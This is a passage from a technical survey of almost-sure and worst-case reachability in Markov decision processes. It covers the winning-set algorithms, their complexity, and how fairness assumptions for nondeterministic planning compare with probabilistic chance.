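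Others then extended the approach to more complicated goals. Hart and Sharir's *Probabilistic Propositional Temporal Logics* (1986) introduced two formal languages for reasoning about random programs without mentioning the values of their transition probabilities. They interpreted one over finite models and the other over infinite models whose transition probabilities all stay above some positive bound. This bound takes the place of the smallest probability $m$ in the finite proof.

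*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) models a program as a Markov chain with additional states in which a scheduler picks the next step, possibly based on the whole history. This is effectively an MDP. The aim was to check automatically whether such a program meets a specification with probability one, whatever the scheduler does. The specification could be any statement in temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

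Ten years later, *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, gave a method for this problem that takes doubly exponential time in the length of the specification. Vardi's general method took triply exponential time. He had also proposed a shortcut that would have removed one exponential, but later found an error in it. The paper also proved that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no method can do fundamentally better. It describes as "well known" that the exact values of the probabilities "are not important" for verification.

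In a Markov chain, a group of states forms a trap if each state in the group can reach every other and no step leads out. In a finite chain, almost every path enters a trap and then visits each of its states infinitely often. The proof again uses repeated blocks, because every state in the trap has a route to every other. The graph alone determines the traps, so finding them does not require the exact probabilities. The reachability theorem is the special case in which each target leads only to itself. The system then reaches $T$ almost surely exactly when every trap it can enter is a target.

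Bustan, Rubin and Vardi, in *Verifying ω-Regular Properties of Markov Chains*, use a stronger form of this fact, in which the path also repeats every possible finite sequence within the group infinitely often. They compare two chains with states $a$ and $b$. In the first, the system always goes from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ back to $a$, so it alternates for ever. The second is the same except that the system stays at $a$ half the time. With probability one it eventually visits $a$ twice in a row, so the probability that it alternates for ever is zero. The result would be the same if the system stayed at $a$ one time in a million.

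### What still depends on the numbers

The supports determine whether the chance of success is zero, one or something in between. If it is in between, its value depends on the probabilities. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis separate the two kinds of work. For a Markov chain, they first use the graph to sort the states into those from which the system reaches the goal with probability one, those from which it does so with probability zero, and the rest. For each remaining state $s$, the chance of success $q_s$ is the average over the next states:

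$$q_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, q_{s'}.$$

A chain of the same shape as M2 might move to the goal with probability 0.3, to the dead end with probability 0.1, and otherwise stay where it is. Its chance $q$ of reaching the goal satisfies $q = 0.3 + 0.6q$, so $q = 0.75$. In M2 the chance is ½. Other transition probabilities can give any chance strictly between zero and one. None of these chains meets the almost-sure standard, not even one that succeeds 999,999 times in a million.

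The states with probability zero or one have to be identified before the equations are solved. For a robot that waits at the door forever, the equation is $q = q$, which every number solves. The waiting robot has no route to the room in the graph, so $q$ must be zero. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove that the equations have exactly one solution once these zeros and ones are set. Their proof uses the fact that the system leaves the remaining states with probability one, which is the same theorem.

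Waiting times also depend on the numbers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and let $w$ be the expected number of attempts. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability $1-p$ the agent is then back where it began:

$$w = 1 + (1-p)\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The average number of attempts is 2 if $p = 1/2$ and 1,000 if $p = 0.001$. Both systems have the same graph, and winning is almost sure in both.

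The block argument shows that in a finite model, a finite-memory policy that wins almost surely has a finite expected wait. Each block of $n$ steps succeeds with probability at least $m^n$, so the agent needs at most $1/m^n$ blocks on average, or $n/m^n$ steps. This bound grows exponentially with the number of states, and in some models the expected wait does too.

For example, suppose the agent must toss a fair coin and get 30 heads in a row, and any tail sends it back to the beginning. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of tosses needed for $k$ heads in a row. The agent first needs $k-1$ heads in a row, which takes $E_{k-1}$ tosses on average, and then tosses once more. Half the time it has to start again:

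$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + \tfrac12 E_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_k = 2E_{k-1} + 2.$$

With $E_0 = 0$ this gives $E_k = 2^{k+1} - 2$. For 30 heads the average is $2^{31} - 2$ tosses, a little over two billion, or about 68 years at one toss per second. The agent wins almost surely, but the average wait is too long to be practical, even though the model has only 31 states and no small probabilities.

Even when the supports guarantee absorption, the probabilities affect how long it takes and where the system ends up. From the middle corner, the man in the textbook example needs four steps on average and is equally likely to finish at home or in the bar. If he instead walks towards the bar two times in three, he still stops with probability one, but he needs 3.6 steps on average and gets home only one time in five.

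The choice between almost-sure winning policies can also depend on the exact probabilities. If the robot has two doors and can push on either as often as it likes, then always pushing on the first and always pushing on the second both win almost surely, but the policy whose door opens more often is quicker on average. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis study this kind of problem, where the goal is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that reach the destination with probability one. With a cost of 1 per step, that is the policy with the shortest expected wait.

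### The break at probability zero

The theorem depends only on whether each transition's probability is zero. If a door opens with probability $p$ on each push, a robot that keeps pushing gets in with probability 1 for every positive $p$, even 0.001, and never gets in when $p = 0$. The expected number of pushes does depend on the size of $p$, since it is $1/p$ and grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

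Adding a rare route into a dead end can stop a policy from winning almost surely while barely reducing its probability of success. Suppose a push opens the door with probability 0.2, but now also wedges it shut with probability 0.001. "Always push" no longer wins almost surely, though it still succeeds with probability 0.2/0.201, or about 0.995. If the probability of opening is also only 0.001, the robot succeeds half the time. The probability of success depends on how likely the dead end is compared with the goal.

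This break limits a common argument for the almost-sure standard. In *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems*, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues (2009) argue that answers about probability zero or one are more robust than numerical ones when a model is only approximate. Their example is a program that chooses at random which of several threads, or strands of a computation, runs next. A designer can require every thread to make progress with probability one, but would have to justify the choice of any lower number. The finished program also need not reproduce the specified probabilities exactly. Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah (2012) make the same argument in *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, and observe that the algorithms for almost-sure winning use only the graph.

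The argument holds when a model has the wrong value for a positive probability, but not when it is wrong about which outcomes are possible. If the door opens one time in fifty and the model uses one in five, the answer is still correct. But an engineer who leaves out a one-in-a-million chance of wedging the door gets a "yes" where the correct answer is "no". Software can introduce the same error by rounding. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, so a program that multiplies many small probabilities together may end up with zero and lose a transition.

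The robot also cannot easily discover such an error by trying. If each push opens a door with probability 0.001, the door stays shut for a thousand pushes in a row with probability 0.37, so a thousand failures are weak evidence that the door never opens.

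## Computing the two sets of winning states, and where they coincide

Both standards depend only on the supports, so a program can check them by searching the model's graph, without arithmetic on probabilities. For each standard, a short algorithm finds every state from which the agent can win, and the two algorithms differ in one condition.

### Working backwards from the goal

For the worst-case standard, the algorithm builds up a set $X$ of states from which the agent is sure to reach a target.

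1. Put the targets into $X$.
2. Add every state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in $X$.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

From a state that joined in round $i$, the agent is sure to reach a target within $i$ steps if in each state it takes the action that qualified that state to join. All outcomes of that action joined in earlier rounds, so the round number falls at every step until the agent reaches a target.

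If a state never joins $X$, each of its actions has at least one outcome outside $X$, since otherwise step 2 would have added the state. An opponent who always picks such an outcome keeps the agent outside $X$ forever, so the agent never reaches a target. The opponent only has to see which action the agent takes, so memory does not help the agent.

A model with six states shows how this works. $G$ is the goal and $L$ is a dead end.

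| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a$ | $s_0$, $G$ |
| $s_0$ | $b$ | $v$ |
| $v$ | only one | $u$, $G$ |
| $u$ | only one | $G$, $L$ |
| $w$ | only one | $G$ |
| $G$ | only one | $G$ |
| $L$ | only one | $L$ |

The first round starts from $\{G\}$ and adds $w$. It cannot add $u$, which may lead to $L$, or $v$, which may lead to $u$. It also cannot add $s_0$, because action $b$ leads to $v$ and action $a$ may lead back to $s_0$, and neither state is in the set. The second round adds nothing, so the worst-case set is $\{G, w\}$.

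### Removing states from a candidate set

The almost-sure algorithm starts at the other end. It takes all states as a candidate set $W$ and removes those that cannot win.

1. Allow only the actions whose outcomes all lie in $W$.
2. Search backwards from the targets for the states that have a route to a target using allowed actions.
3. Remove all other states from $W$. If there were any, go back to step 1.

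On the same example it runs as follows.

| Round | Candidate set | Newly forbidden action | Removed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $G, L, w, u, v, s_0$ | none | $L$ |
| 2 | $G, w, u, v, s_0$ | the one at $u$ | $u$ |
| 3 | $G, w, v, s_0$ | the one at $v$ | $v$ |
| 4 | $G, w, s_0$ | $b$ at $s_0$ | none |

The almost-sure set is $\{G, w, s_0\}$. One round is not enough to compute it, because $u$ and $v$ both have a route to $G$ in the full graph. The algorithm can rule out $u$ only after removing $L$, and $v$ only after removing $u$. If all outcomes of each action are equally likely, the agent succeeds from $u$ with probability ½ and from $v$ with probability ¾.

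Every state that remains at the end is winning. Allowed actions never lead out of $W$, and every state in $W$ has a route to a target, so by the finite-model theorem, some policy wins almost surely.

The algorithm also never removes a winning state. Suppose a policy $\sigma$ wins almost surely from $s$. Before it reaches a target, $\sigma$ cannot enter a state from which no policy wins almost surely, because it would do so with positive probability and then fail with positive probability. So until it reaches a target, $\sigma$ uses only actions whose outcomes are all winning states. As long as $W$ contains every winning state, these actions are allowed, and some path under $\sigma$ leads to a target. Step 3 therefore keeps $s$ in this round and, by induction, in every later one.

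### The condition that differs

Both algorithms repeat an operation on sets until it changes nothing, and mathematicians call a set that an operation leaves unchanged a fixed point. The symbol $\mu$ stands for the smallest fixed point, which one finds by starting from the empty set and adding. The symbol $\nu$ stands for the largest, which one finds by starting from all states and removing. With $T$ for the set of targets and $\mathrm{supp}(s,a)$ for the support of action $a$ in state $s$, the worst-case set is

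$$\mu X.\; T \cup \{\, s : \text{some } a \text{ has } \mathrm{supp}(s,a) \subseteq X \,\}$$

and the almost-sure set is

$$\nu Y.\; \mu X.\; T \cup \{\, s : \text{some } a \text{ has } \mathrm{supp}(s,a) \subseteq Y \text{ and } \mathrm{supp}(s,a) \cap X \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

In both formulas, $X$ grows backwards from the targets. The worst-case formula requires every outcome of the action to lie in $X$, so every outcome must bring the agent closer to a target. The almost-sure formula requires only one outcome to lie in $X$, and the others may lie anywhere in the candidate set $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ were the same set, the two conditions would be identical. Action $a$ at $s_0$ fails the worst-case condition because one of its outcomes, $s_0$, is not in $X$. It passes the almost-sure condition because $G$ is in $X$ and $s_0$ is in $Y$.

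In the almost-sure condition, the requirement $\mathrm{supp}(s,a) \subseteq Y$ is as strict as the worst-case standard, since one bad outcome rules out an action, however unlikely that outcome is. The requirement $\mathrm{supp}(s,a) \cap X \neq \emptyset$ is more lenient because it relies on chance. A helpful outcome only has to remain possible, and is then treated as one that will eventually occur.

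*Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) treats these conditions as two operators on sets of vertices, the "controllable predecessor" and the "almost-sure predecessor". In *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness*, Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) start from the standard algorithm for games in which the agent must visit certain states infinitely often. To adapt it to an opponent who has to play fairly, they replace the controllable predecessor with the almost-sure predecessor in one place and change nothing else.

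*Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (2026) extends the nested formula to systems with a continuum of states. The removals might go on forever there, so the paper assumes that they stop and verifies this in each of its case studies. In a finite model they always stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state.

### From the winning set to a policy

In each state, the policy for the worst-case set takes the action that caused the state to be added to $X$. For the almost-sure set, we use the distance policy built earlier from a strong cyclic plan, which takes the first action of a shortest route to a target among routes that use only allowed actions. The backward search in the last round computes the distances. In the example, this policy takes $a$ at $s_0$ and the only action at $w$, and both states have distance 1.

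Choosing only allowed actions does not guarantee that the agent reaches a target. If the agent at $s_0$ could also wait, waiting would be allowed because it never leaves the set, but an agent that always waited would never reach a target. Choosing actions by distance prevents this, because each action must be one that can bring the agent nearer. The agent can also do without the distances by choosing among its allowed actions with equal probability. It then has a route to a target from every state it may visit, so by the finite-model theorem it wins almost surely.

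Both policies are memoryless. Memory cannot enlarge either set, because the proofs that the algorithms find every winning state also cover policies with memory. In each set, one memoryless policy wins from every state, so the agent does not need a separate policy for each starting state. Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues (2011) state this for the almost-sure case in *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives*.

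The policy built from distances can be slow. Suppose one action leads to the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise back to the same state, while another always reaches the goal in two steps. The policy selects the first action, which takes 1,000 steps on average. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses the distances to bound such delays. If no state is more than $D$ steps from a target under the policy, the earlier bound of $n/m^n$ steps on the expected wait tightens to $D/m^D$, which is exactly 1,000 in this example.

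### How long the search takes

Let $e$ be the number of arrows in the graph, and let $n$ now count its vertices, which are the states and the actions available in them. The worst-case algorithm can run in time proportional to $e$ because it handles each arrow once. For each action, it stores the number of outcomes not yet in $X$ and lowers that count whenever it adds one of them to $X$. When the count reaches zero, it adds the state where that action is available to $X$.

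The almost-sure algorithm may need many rounds. One example is a chain of states $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ in which the agent can wait or gamble. A gamble in $x_i$ leads to the goal or to $x_{i-1}$, and $x_0$ is a dead end. The first round removes $x_0$, the second removes $x_1$, and so on to the end of the chain. Since each round may search the whole graph, the total time can be proportional to $n \cdot e$.

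The classical version of the algorithm includes a shortcut. Whenever it removes some states, it also removes every state in which every action could lead to a removed one, and repeats this until no such states remain. On the six-state example, it removes $L$, $u$ and $v$ at once. The shortcut doesn't help on the chain, because there the agent can always avoid the risk by waiting.

Long chains of this kind seem to be rare. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that when all graphs are equally likely, the expected number of rounds is bounded by a constant, and the chance of needing more than a constant number is below $(3/4)^n$. If every vertex instead has a fixed number of outgoing arrows, the expected number of rounds grows at most logarithmically. In both cases the average running time is linear in the size of the graph. Their version of the algorithm solves the harder task of visiting a set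 of states infinitely often, which amounts to reachability when every target leads only to itself. Engineers do not draw their models at random, so these results explain why the simple method often does well but do not guarantee that it will.

Baral, Eiter and Zhao compute the same set with counters in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning*. For each state, their algorithm stores a lower bound on the length of the shortest route to the goal and repeatedly raises it. Once the bound exceeds the greatest length a shortest route could have, the algorithm excludes the state and every action that may lead to it. The running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, which matches a careful implementation of the method that Cimatti and colleagues published in 2003. Baral and colleagues also proved that deciding whether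 a strong plan exists and deciding whether a strong cyclic plan exists are both P-complete. Both are therefore among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and researchers do not expect large gains from running many processors in parallel.

Until recently the almost-sure problem looked harder than the worst-case one. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* gave a linear bound for reaching a target against an adversary, but its best bound for an MDP was $e \cdot n^{2/3}$. This gap is surprising because chance is a weaker opponent than an adversary. It arises because computing the almost-sure set takes repeated passes, while the worst-case set needs only one.

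Faster algorithms use end components to avoid the loop. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever and travel from any state to any other. Within an end component, the agent can reach every state almost surely. In the chain, each $x_i$ with its waiting action is a one-state end component.

Once a program has found the largest end components, it can treat each one that contains a target as a target, merge each of the others into a single state, and keep only the actions that may leave the component. Every policy then reaches a target or a dead end with probability one. So the agent wins almost surely from exactly those states where it can avoid the dead ends, and one backward pass from the dead ends finds these states. For the chain, merging deletes the waiting actions, and a single pass from $x_0$ then removes every $x_i$.

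Most of the running time now goes into finding the end components. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs*, find them in near-linear expected time, which brings almost-sure reachability down to near-linear time too. Their algorithm looks for a group of states that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. Such a group is always an end component. The algorithm removes it, along with all states that cannot avoid the risk of entering it, and repeats. Each removal deletes arrows and may break up the remaining groups, so a randomised routine keeps track of them in total expected time proportional to $e \log^4 n$.

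The 2019 algorithm is deterministic apart from that routine, and whether a deterministic algorithm could match it was then an open question. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Decremental Graphs* (2024) gives a deterministic routine for the same task. The routine's total time is $e$ times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $e$. Replacing the randomised routine with this one should give a deterministic algorithm for almost-sure reachability in almost-linear time.

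These bounds omit constant factors and describe growth on very large graphs. With a million vertices and ten million arrows, $n \cdot e$ is $10^{13}$, and an older bound of $e\sqrt{e}$ is about $3 \times 10^{10}$. The near-linear bound $e \log_2^4 n$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$, roughly fifty times the older one. At ten arrows per vertex, the near-linear bound is smaller than the older one only above several hundred billion vertices.

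Simple methods also do well in practice. Many tools use symbolic algorithms, which store sets of states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram and operate on a whole set at a time. Researchers measure such algorithms by the number of set operations. The simplest symbolic method for finding end components needs about $n^2$ operations in the worst case, and *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, 2021) reduced this to about $n^{1.5}$. Yet *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) reports that an earlier comparison had found the simple method faster in practice than rivals with better theoretical bounds.

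Their own algorithm has the same $n^2$ bound as the simple method but deletes actions that cannot belong to any end component as soon as it finds them. They built it into Storm, a widely used program for checking probabilistic systems, and ran it on 368 standard benchmarks with a limit of 240 seconds each. It solved 19 more than the simple method, and on the 149 that both solved it was 3.81 times faster on average.

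For more complicated goals, such as visiting $k$ sets of targets in a fixed order, chance can be easier to handle than an adversary. According to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*, any algorithm for the game against an adversary needs time of about $k \cdot e$, unless certain widely believed conjectures are false. For an MDP, the paper gives an algorithm whose running time barely depends on $k$. This may be because an agent inside an end component can visit all of its states, in any order, with probability one.

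### When variables describe the states

Designers usually describe states with variables instead of listing them. For example, they might describe a building with 30 doors by 30 variables, each "open" or "shut", and give rules for how actions change them. The description fits on a page, but the graph has $2^{30}$ states, more than a billion. Writing out the graph and running either algorithm on it takes time exponential in the length of the description.

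Both problems are EXPTIME-complete, which means that they can be solved in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be efficiently translated into them. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so these two have none in general either.

The proof uses an imaginary computer, the alternating machine, whose computation is a contest between two players. At some steps one player chooses how the computation continues and tries to make the machine accept its input. At other steps the second player chooses and tries to make it reject. Every problem solvable in exponential time is solvable by such a machine with a polynomial amount of memory. To turn the machine into a planning problem:

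- Variables record the contents of the memory.
- The agent makes the first player's choices.
- Each choice of the second player becomes an action with several possible outcomes.
- The goal is a state in which the machine has accepted.

Another set of variables counts the steps and stops the machine after a fixed, exponentially large number of them, so every computation is finite. If the agent's policy allows even one computation that fails to accept, that computation has positive probability, so the policy fails both the almost-sure and the worst-case standards. The same construction therefore proves both problems hard.

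*Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* remarks in passing that planning problems in compact form are NP-complete. This understates the complexity of these two problems unless NP = EXPTIME.

### Three kinds of problem with one answer

The step counter makes the two standards agree because it rules out endless delay. Suppose every failing path fails irreversibly at some finite point. If a policy allows one failing path, the part of that path up to the failure has positive probability, and every path that starts the same way also fails, so the policy fails with positive probability. A policy therefore wins almost surely only if no compatible path fails, which is the worst-case standard. The jammed door is different because the robot may still get in after any number of failed pushes.

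**Graphs without cycles.** If the only cycles are self-loops at the goal and the dead ends, every path reaches the goal or a dead end in fewer steps than there are states. Any path that fails is therefore in a dead end by then, and the two standards agree on every policy. In the six-state example, the only cycle apart from the self-loops at $G$ and $L$ arises because action $a$ may return to $s_0$. Without action $a$, the almost-sure algorithm also removes $s_0$ and ends with $\{G, w\}$, the worst-case set.

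Many models contain cycles, if only because a robot can walk down a corridor and back. The two sets of winning states are still equal if every action on these cycles has a single outcome. Suppose a deterministic memoryless policy wins almost surely, but one of its paths never reaches the goal. Because the model is finite, that path repeats a state, so the policy's chain contains a cycle that avoids the goal. Every action on the cycle has one outcome, so an agent that enters it never leaves. The agent enters it with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption that the policy wins almost surely. Every such policy is therefore a worst-case plan.

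In this case the two standards agree on which states are winning, but not on every policy. A robot that tosses a coin at each end of the corridor to decide whether to walk back or go through an open door wins almost surely, yet it might walk up and down forever. When every action has a single outcome, the two standards also agree on whether an agent that cannot see the state can win.

**Goals with a step limit.** If the agent has to arrive within $N$ steps, every failure is final at step $N$, so the two standards again agree. The winning states can be found by stopping the worst-case algorithm after $N$ rounds. With a deadline, requiring probability one is therefore as strict as requiring success in the worst case. A robot allowed a thousand pushes fails with probability $0.8^{1000}$, or about $10^{-97}$, and still does not meet the almost-sure standard. A useful requirement with a deadline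 has to set a probability below one, such as 99%, and checking it requires the exact probabilities.

Floating-point arithmetic can give the wrong answer for a goal like this. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers cannot distinguish $1 - 10^{-97}$ from 1, so a program that calculates the robot's chance of success gets exactly 1. A graph search avoids this error because it finds the path with a thousand failures.

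A safety goal is to avoid bad states forever. It has no deadline, and the model may contain cycles, but a path that fails enters a bad state at some particular step and cannot undo the failure. If the goal is never to wedge the door, "always push" succeeds on every path. A policy with any positive probability of ramming fails both standards.

The algorithm for safety goals is the almost-sure algorithm without its backward search. Start with all states that are not bad, remove every state in which each action may lead outside the set, and repeat until nothing changes. In fixed-point form, with $B$ for the set of bad states, the result is

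$$\nu Y.\; \{\, s \notin B : \text{some } a \text{ has } \mathrm{supp}(s,a) \subseteq Y \,\}.$$

The condition on actions is the stricter half of the condition for almost-sure reachability. An almost-sure winning policy therefore also achieves the safety goal of never leaving the set of winning states before it reaches a target. Winning with probability one and winning against an adversary are equivalent for safety goals, so the policy achieves this goal on every path. A path can miss the target only by staying in the winning states forever.

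For safety goals, limit-sure winning gives the same winning states as almost-sure winning. This weaker condition asks only that, for every margin above zero, some policy succeed with probability at least one minus that margin. In any state that the safety algorithm removes, every action has a positive probability of leading to a bad state or to one removed earlier. Whatever the agent does, it therefore enters a bad state within $n$ steps with probability at least $m^n$, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the smallest positive transition probability. The agent's best chance of staying safe is thus either 1 or at most $1 - m^n$, so limit-sure winning requires it to be 1.

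*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that worst-case, almost-sure and limit-sure winning also coincide for safety goals in a harder setting, where several agents play as a team against opponents and cannot coordinate by tossing a common coin. An algorithm that repeatedly shrinks the set of safe states decides all three in polynomial time.

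## Chance compared with a fair adversary

Treating chance as an opponent rules out "always push", even though that policy wins almost surely. Perhaps the opponent has too much freedom, and one restricted by a suitable rule would be no harder to beat than chance. A planner could then ignore probabilities and check whether every path that satisfies the rule reaches the goal.

### A rule for the opponent

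Planning researchers have studied state-action fairness more closely than any other fairness rule. An infinite path is fair if, whenever the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ infinitely often, each outcome in $\mathrm{supp}(s,a)$ follows infinitely often. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, call this strong fairness of transitions, and Banerjee and colleagues call a slightly more general version strong transition fairness.

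In M1, the loop with a fair coin, the only path that misses the goal is the one that stays in $s_0$ forever. That path is unfair because it repeats the same step infinitely often without ever getting the outcome $G$, so every fair path reaches $G$. In M2, which has a dead end, a fair path can still miss the goal. The path that goes straight from $s_0$ to $L$ and stays there is fair, because it visits $s_0$ only once and $L$ has only one outcome. The fairness rule restricts the adversary only at states to which the path keeps returning, so the adversary can send the system into the dead end on the first visit to $s_0$.

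No finite sequence of events can violate fairness. A fair adversary may keep the door shut for a million pushes, as long as the door would eventually open if the robot kept pushing. "Always push" therefore succeeds on every fair path, but there is no limit on the number of pushes it may need and, unlike under chance, no average waiting time.

### Memoryless policies

Whatever policy the agent follows, the fair paths have total probability one. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability $p > 0$. From any moment on, the chance that the agent takes $a$ in $s$ at least $k$ more times without it ever leading to $s'$ is at most $(1-p)^k$. This tends to zero as $k$ grows, so the chance of infinitely many attempts, none of which leads to $s'$, is zero. There are finitely many combinations of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ and countably many moments to start from. The unfair paths are therefore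 a countable union of events of probability zero and have total probability zero.

So if a policy reaches the goal on every fair path, it wins almost surely. The converse is true for simple policies:

*In a finite MDP, a deterministic memoryless policy wins almost surely if and only if every fair path compatible with it visits $T$.*

Suppose $\sigma$ is such a policy and wins almost surely. By the finite-model theorem, every state reachable under $\sigma$ has a route to $T$. Take any fair path compatible with $\sigma$. There are finitely many states, so the path visits some of them infinitely often. Let $s$ be one of these with the shortest route to $T$, of length $d$. If $d=0$, the path visits $T$. Otherwise, the first step on the route is a possible outcome of the action that $\sigma$ always takes in $s$. The agent takes this action in $s$ infinitely often, so by fairness the path visits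 that outcome infinitely often. But that outcome has a route to $T$ of length $d-1$, which contradicts the choice of $s$.

The proof requires a deterministic policy, because the fairness rule restricts the outcomes of actions but not the agent's random choices. For example, a robot that chooses at random between pushing and waiting wins almost surely, yet the path on which it waits forever is fair, since waiting has only one outcome. Modelling the agent's random choice as a separate step with its own possible outcomes removes the problem.

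Van Glabbeek and Höfner use the same distance argument for systems without choices. They also prove that, on finite systems, no fairness rule that permits every finite beginning of a run can guarantee the goal in more cases. If a reachable state has no route to the goal, such a rule cannot exclude the finite sequence of steps that leads there. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, prove the equivalence for strong cyclic plans that map states to actions. They call it a "folk" characterisation, one that researchers knew but rarely spelled out.

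### An agent that waits for the pattern to break

Memory can break the equivalence. Consider an agent with a coin and the following model.

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| coin in hand | toss | heads, tails |
| heads | pick up | coin in hand |
| heads | leave | goal |
| tails | pick up | coin in hand |
| tails | leave | goal |

The agent tosses the coin until a result breaks the alternating pattern of heads and tails, starting with heads, and then goes to the goal. The policy needs two internal modes to track whether heads or tails comes next in the pattern. With a fair coin, the first $n$ tosses all follow the pattern with probability $1/2^n$, so the agent reaches the goal with probability one, after two tosses on average.

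Now suppose an opponent chooses the results and alternates heads and tails forever. The agent tosses infinitely often and gets each result infinitely often. Every other action on this path has a single outcome, so the path is fair, yet the agent never leaves.

This contradicts the 2019 preprint *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, which claims that winning on all fair paths and winning with probability one are equivalent "for every finite-state policy", meaning every policy with finitely many internal modes. The published version, *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020), keeps the claim and the proof. The proof forms a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a state and a mode, and assumes that a fair path must end up in a trap of that chain and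 visit all of it. But the fairness rule mentions only states, not modes. The alternating path is fair in the coin model, yet in the chain of pairs it never takes the step from "coin in hand, expecting heads" to tails.

The error has little effect because Aminof and colleagues use the claim later in the paper only to transfer a complexity result, which requires only that the two standards agree on whether *some* winning policy exists. They do agree. If any policy wins on every fair path, it wins almost surely. Some deterministic memoryless policy then also wins almost surely, and by the theorem above that policy wins on every fair path. In the coin model, for example, the agent can toss once and leave. A follow-up by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, *Beyond strong-cyclic*, restricts the corresponding lemma to memoryless policies.

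The follow-up also uses the standard repair of counting the policy's memory as part of the state. The coin model then has two versions of "coin in hand", one for each mode. On the alternating path, the toss in "coin in hand, expecting heads" always gives heads, so the path is now unfair. The policy is memoryless in the enlarged model, so the theorem applies. The enlargement does not change the probability of any event, but it makes the fairness rule stricter. Every path that is fair in the enlarged model is also fair in the original, but the converse can fail.

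The repair has a drawback, because which behaviour of the environment counts as fair now depends on what the agent remembers. Van Glabbeek and Höfner note a related weakness: modelling the same system with more states can change which paths count as fair. Suppose the designer adds the number of pushes so far to the state of the jammed door. Every path that fails forever then visits each state only once, so the rule never applies and the path is fair. The extra states make no difference under chance, because each push still opens the door with probability 0.2.

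If policies can use unlimited memory, no rule based only on supports works for all of them. The follow-up describes an agent that keeps a counter, starting at 1. At each step the environment picks left or right. The agent lowers the counter for left, raises it for right, and goes to the goal when the counter reaches zero. If left has probability 1/2 or more, the agent wins almost surely. If left has probability 0.4, it reaches the goal with probability 2/3. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on supports cannot distinguish them.

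### Goals that depend on order

Planning researchers also study goals written in temporal logic, which can concern the order of events. Aminof and colleagues show that for such goals a fair adversary can be strictly harder to beat than chance. Their model has three states and only one action, so the agent has no choices to make. The system moves from $l$ to $m$, from $m$ to either $l$ or $r$, and from $r$ back to $m$. The goal is for the system to be in $l$ at some point and again two steps later.

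If both outcomes at $m$ have probability ½, each visit to $l$ leads back to $l$ two steps later half the time, and the system keeps returning to $l$ until this happens. The goal has probability one. Now take the path

$$l,\; m,\; r,\; m,\; l,\; m,\; r,\; m,\; \dots$$

This path goes from $m$ to both $l$ and $r$ infinitely often, so it is fair. But the system is in $r$ two steps after every $l$, so the goal is never achieved. The agent has no choices to make, so no policy wins on all fair paths. The two standards therefore differ on whether the goal is achievable, whereas with the coin-tossing agent they differed on one odd policy.

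According to the preprint, under chance any finite sequence of steps that is possible infinitely often will occur with probability one, but state-action fairness guarantees this only for single steps. A fair adversary can therefore correlate one choice with the next forever, whereas independent random draws do so with probability zero.

Reachability avoids the problem because it can be expressed in terms of which states the path visits infinitely often. Under a deterministic memoryless policy in a finite model, the states that a fair path visits infinitely often form a trap, because by fairness no step leads out of the set and the path keeps travelling between its members. Almost every random path also ends in a trap and visits all of it infinitely often, and the system enters every reachable trap with positive probability. So the two standards agree on any goal that depends only on the states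 visited infinitely often. The three-state model is a single trap, and its paths differ in the order in which they visit the same states.

### The unsound algorithms

A planner usually handles a goal like "$l$, and $l$ again two steps later" by adding a monitor to the model. The monitor is a small automaton that reads the path and records how much of the goal has come about. The planner then works in three steps:

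1. Build a monitor that accepts exactly the paths that meet the goal.
2. Run it side by side with the model, so that each state of the combined system is a pair of a model state and a monitor state.
3. Solve the combined system with the monitor's acceptance condition as the goal.

Aminof and colleagues prove that this method is correct for chance, since the monitor doesn't change any probabilities. For state-action fairness, the method can report a solution where none exists. In the three-state example, the monitor has to distinguish an $m$ that follows an $l$ from an $m$ that follows an $r$. On the troublesome path, an $m$ that follows an $l$ always leads to $r$. The path is therefore unfair in the combined system, so the planner ignores it and reports that the goal is achievable. They also prove that the method fails with any deterministic monitor for another goal on the same three states,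 one that every path except this one meets.

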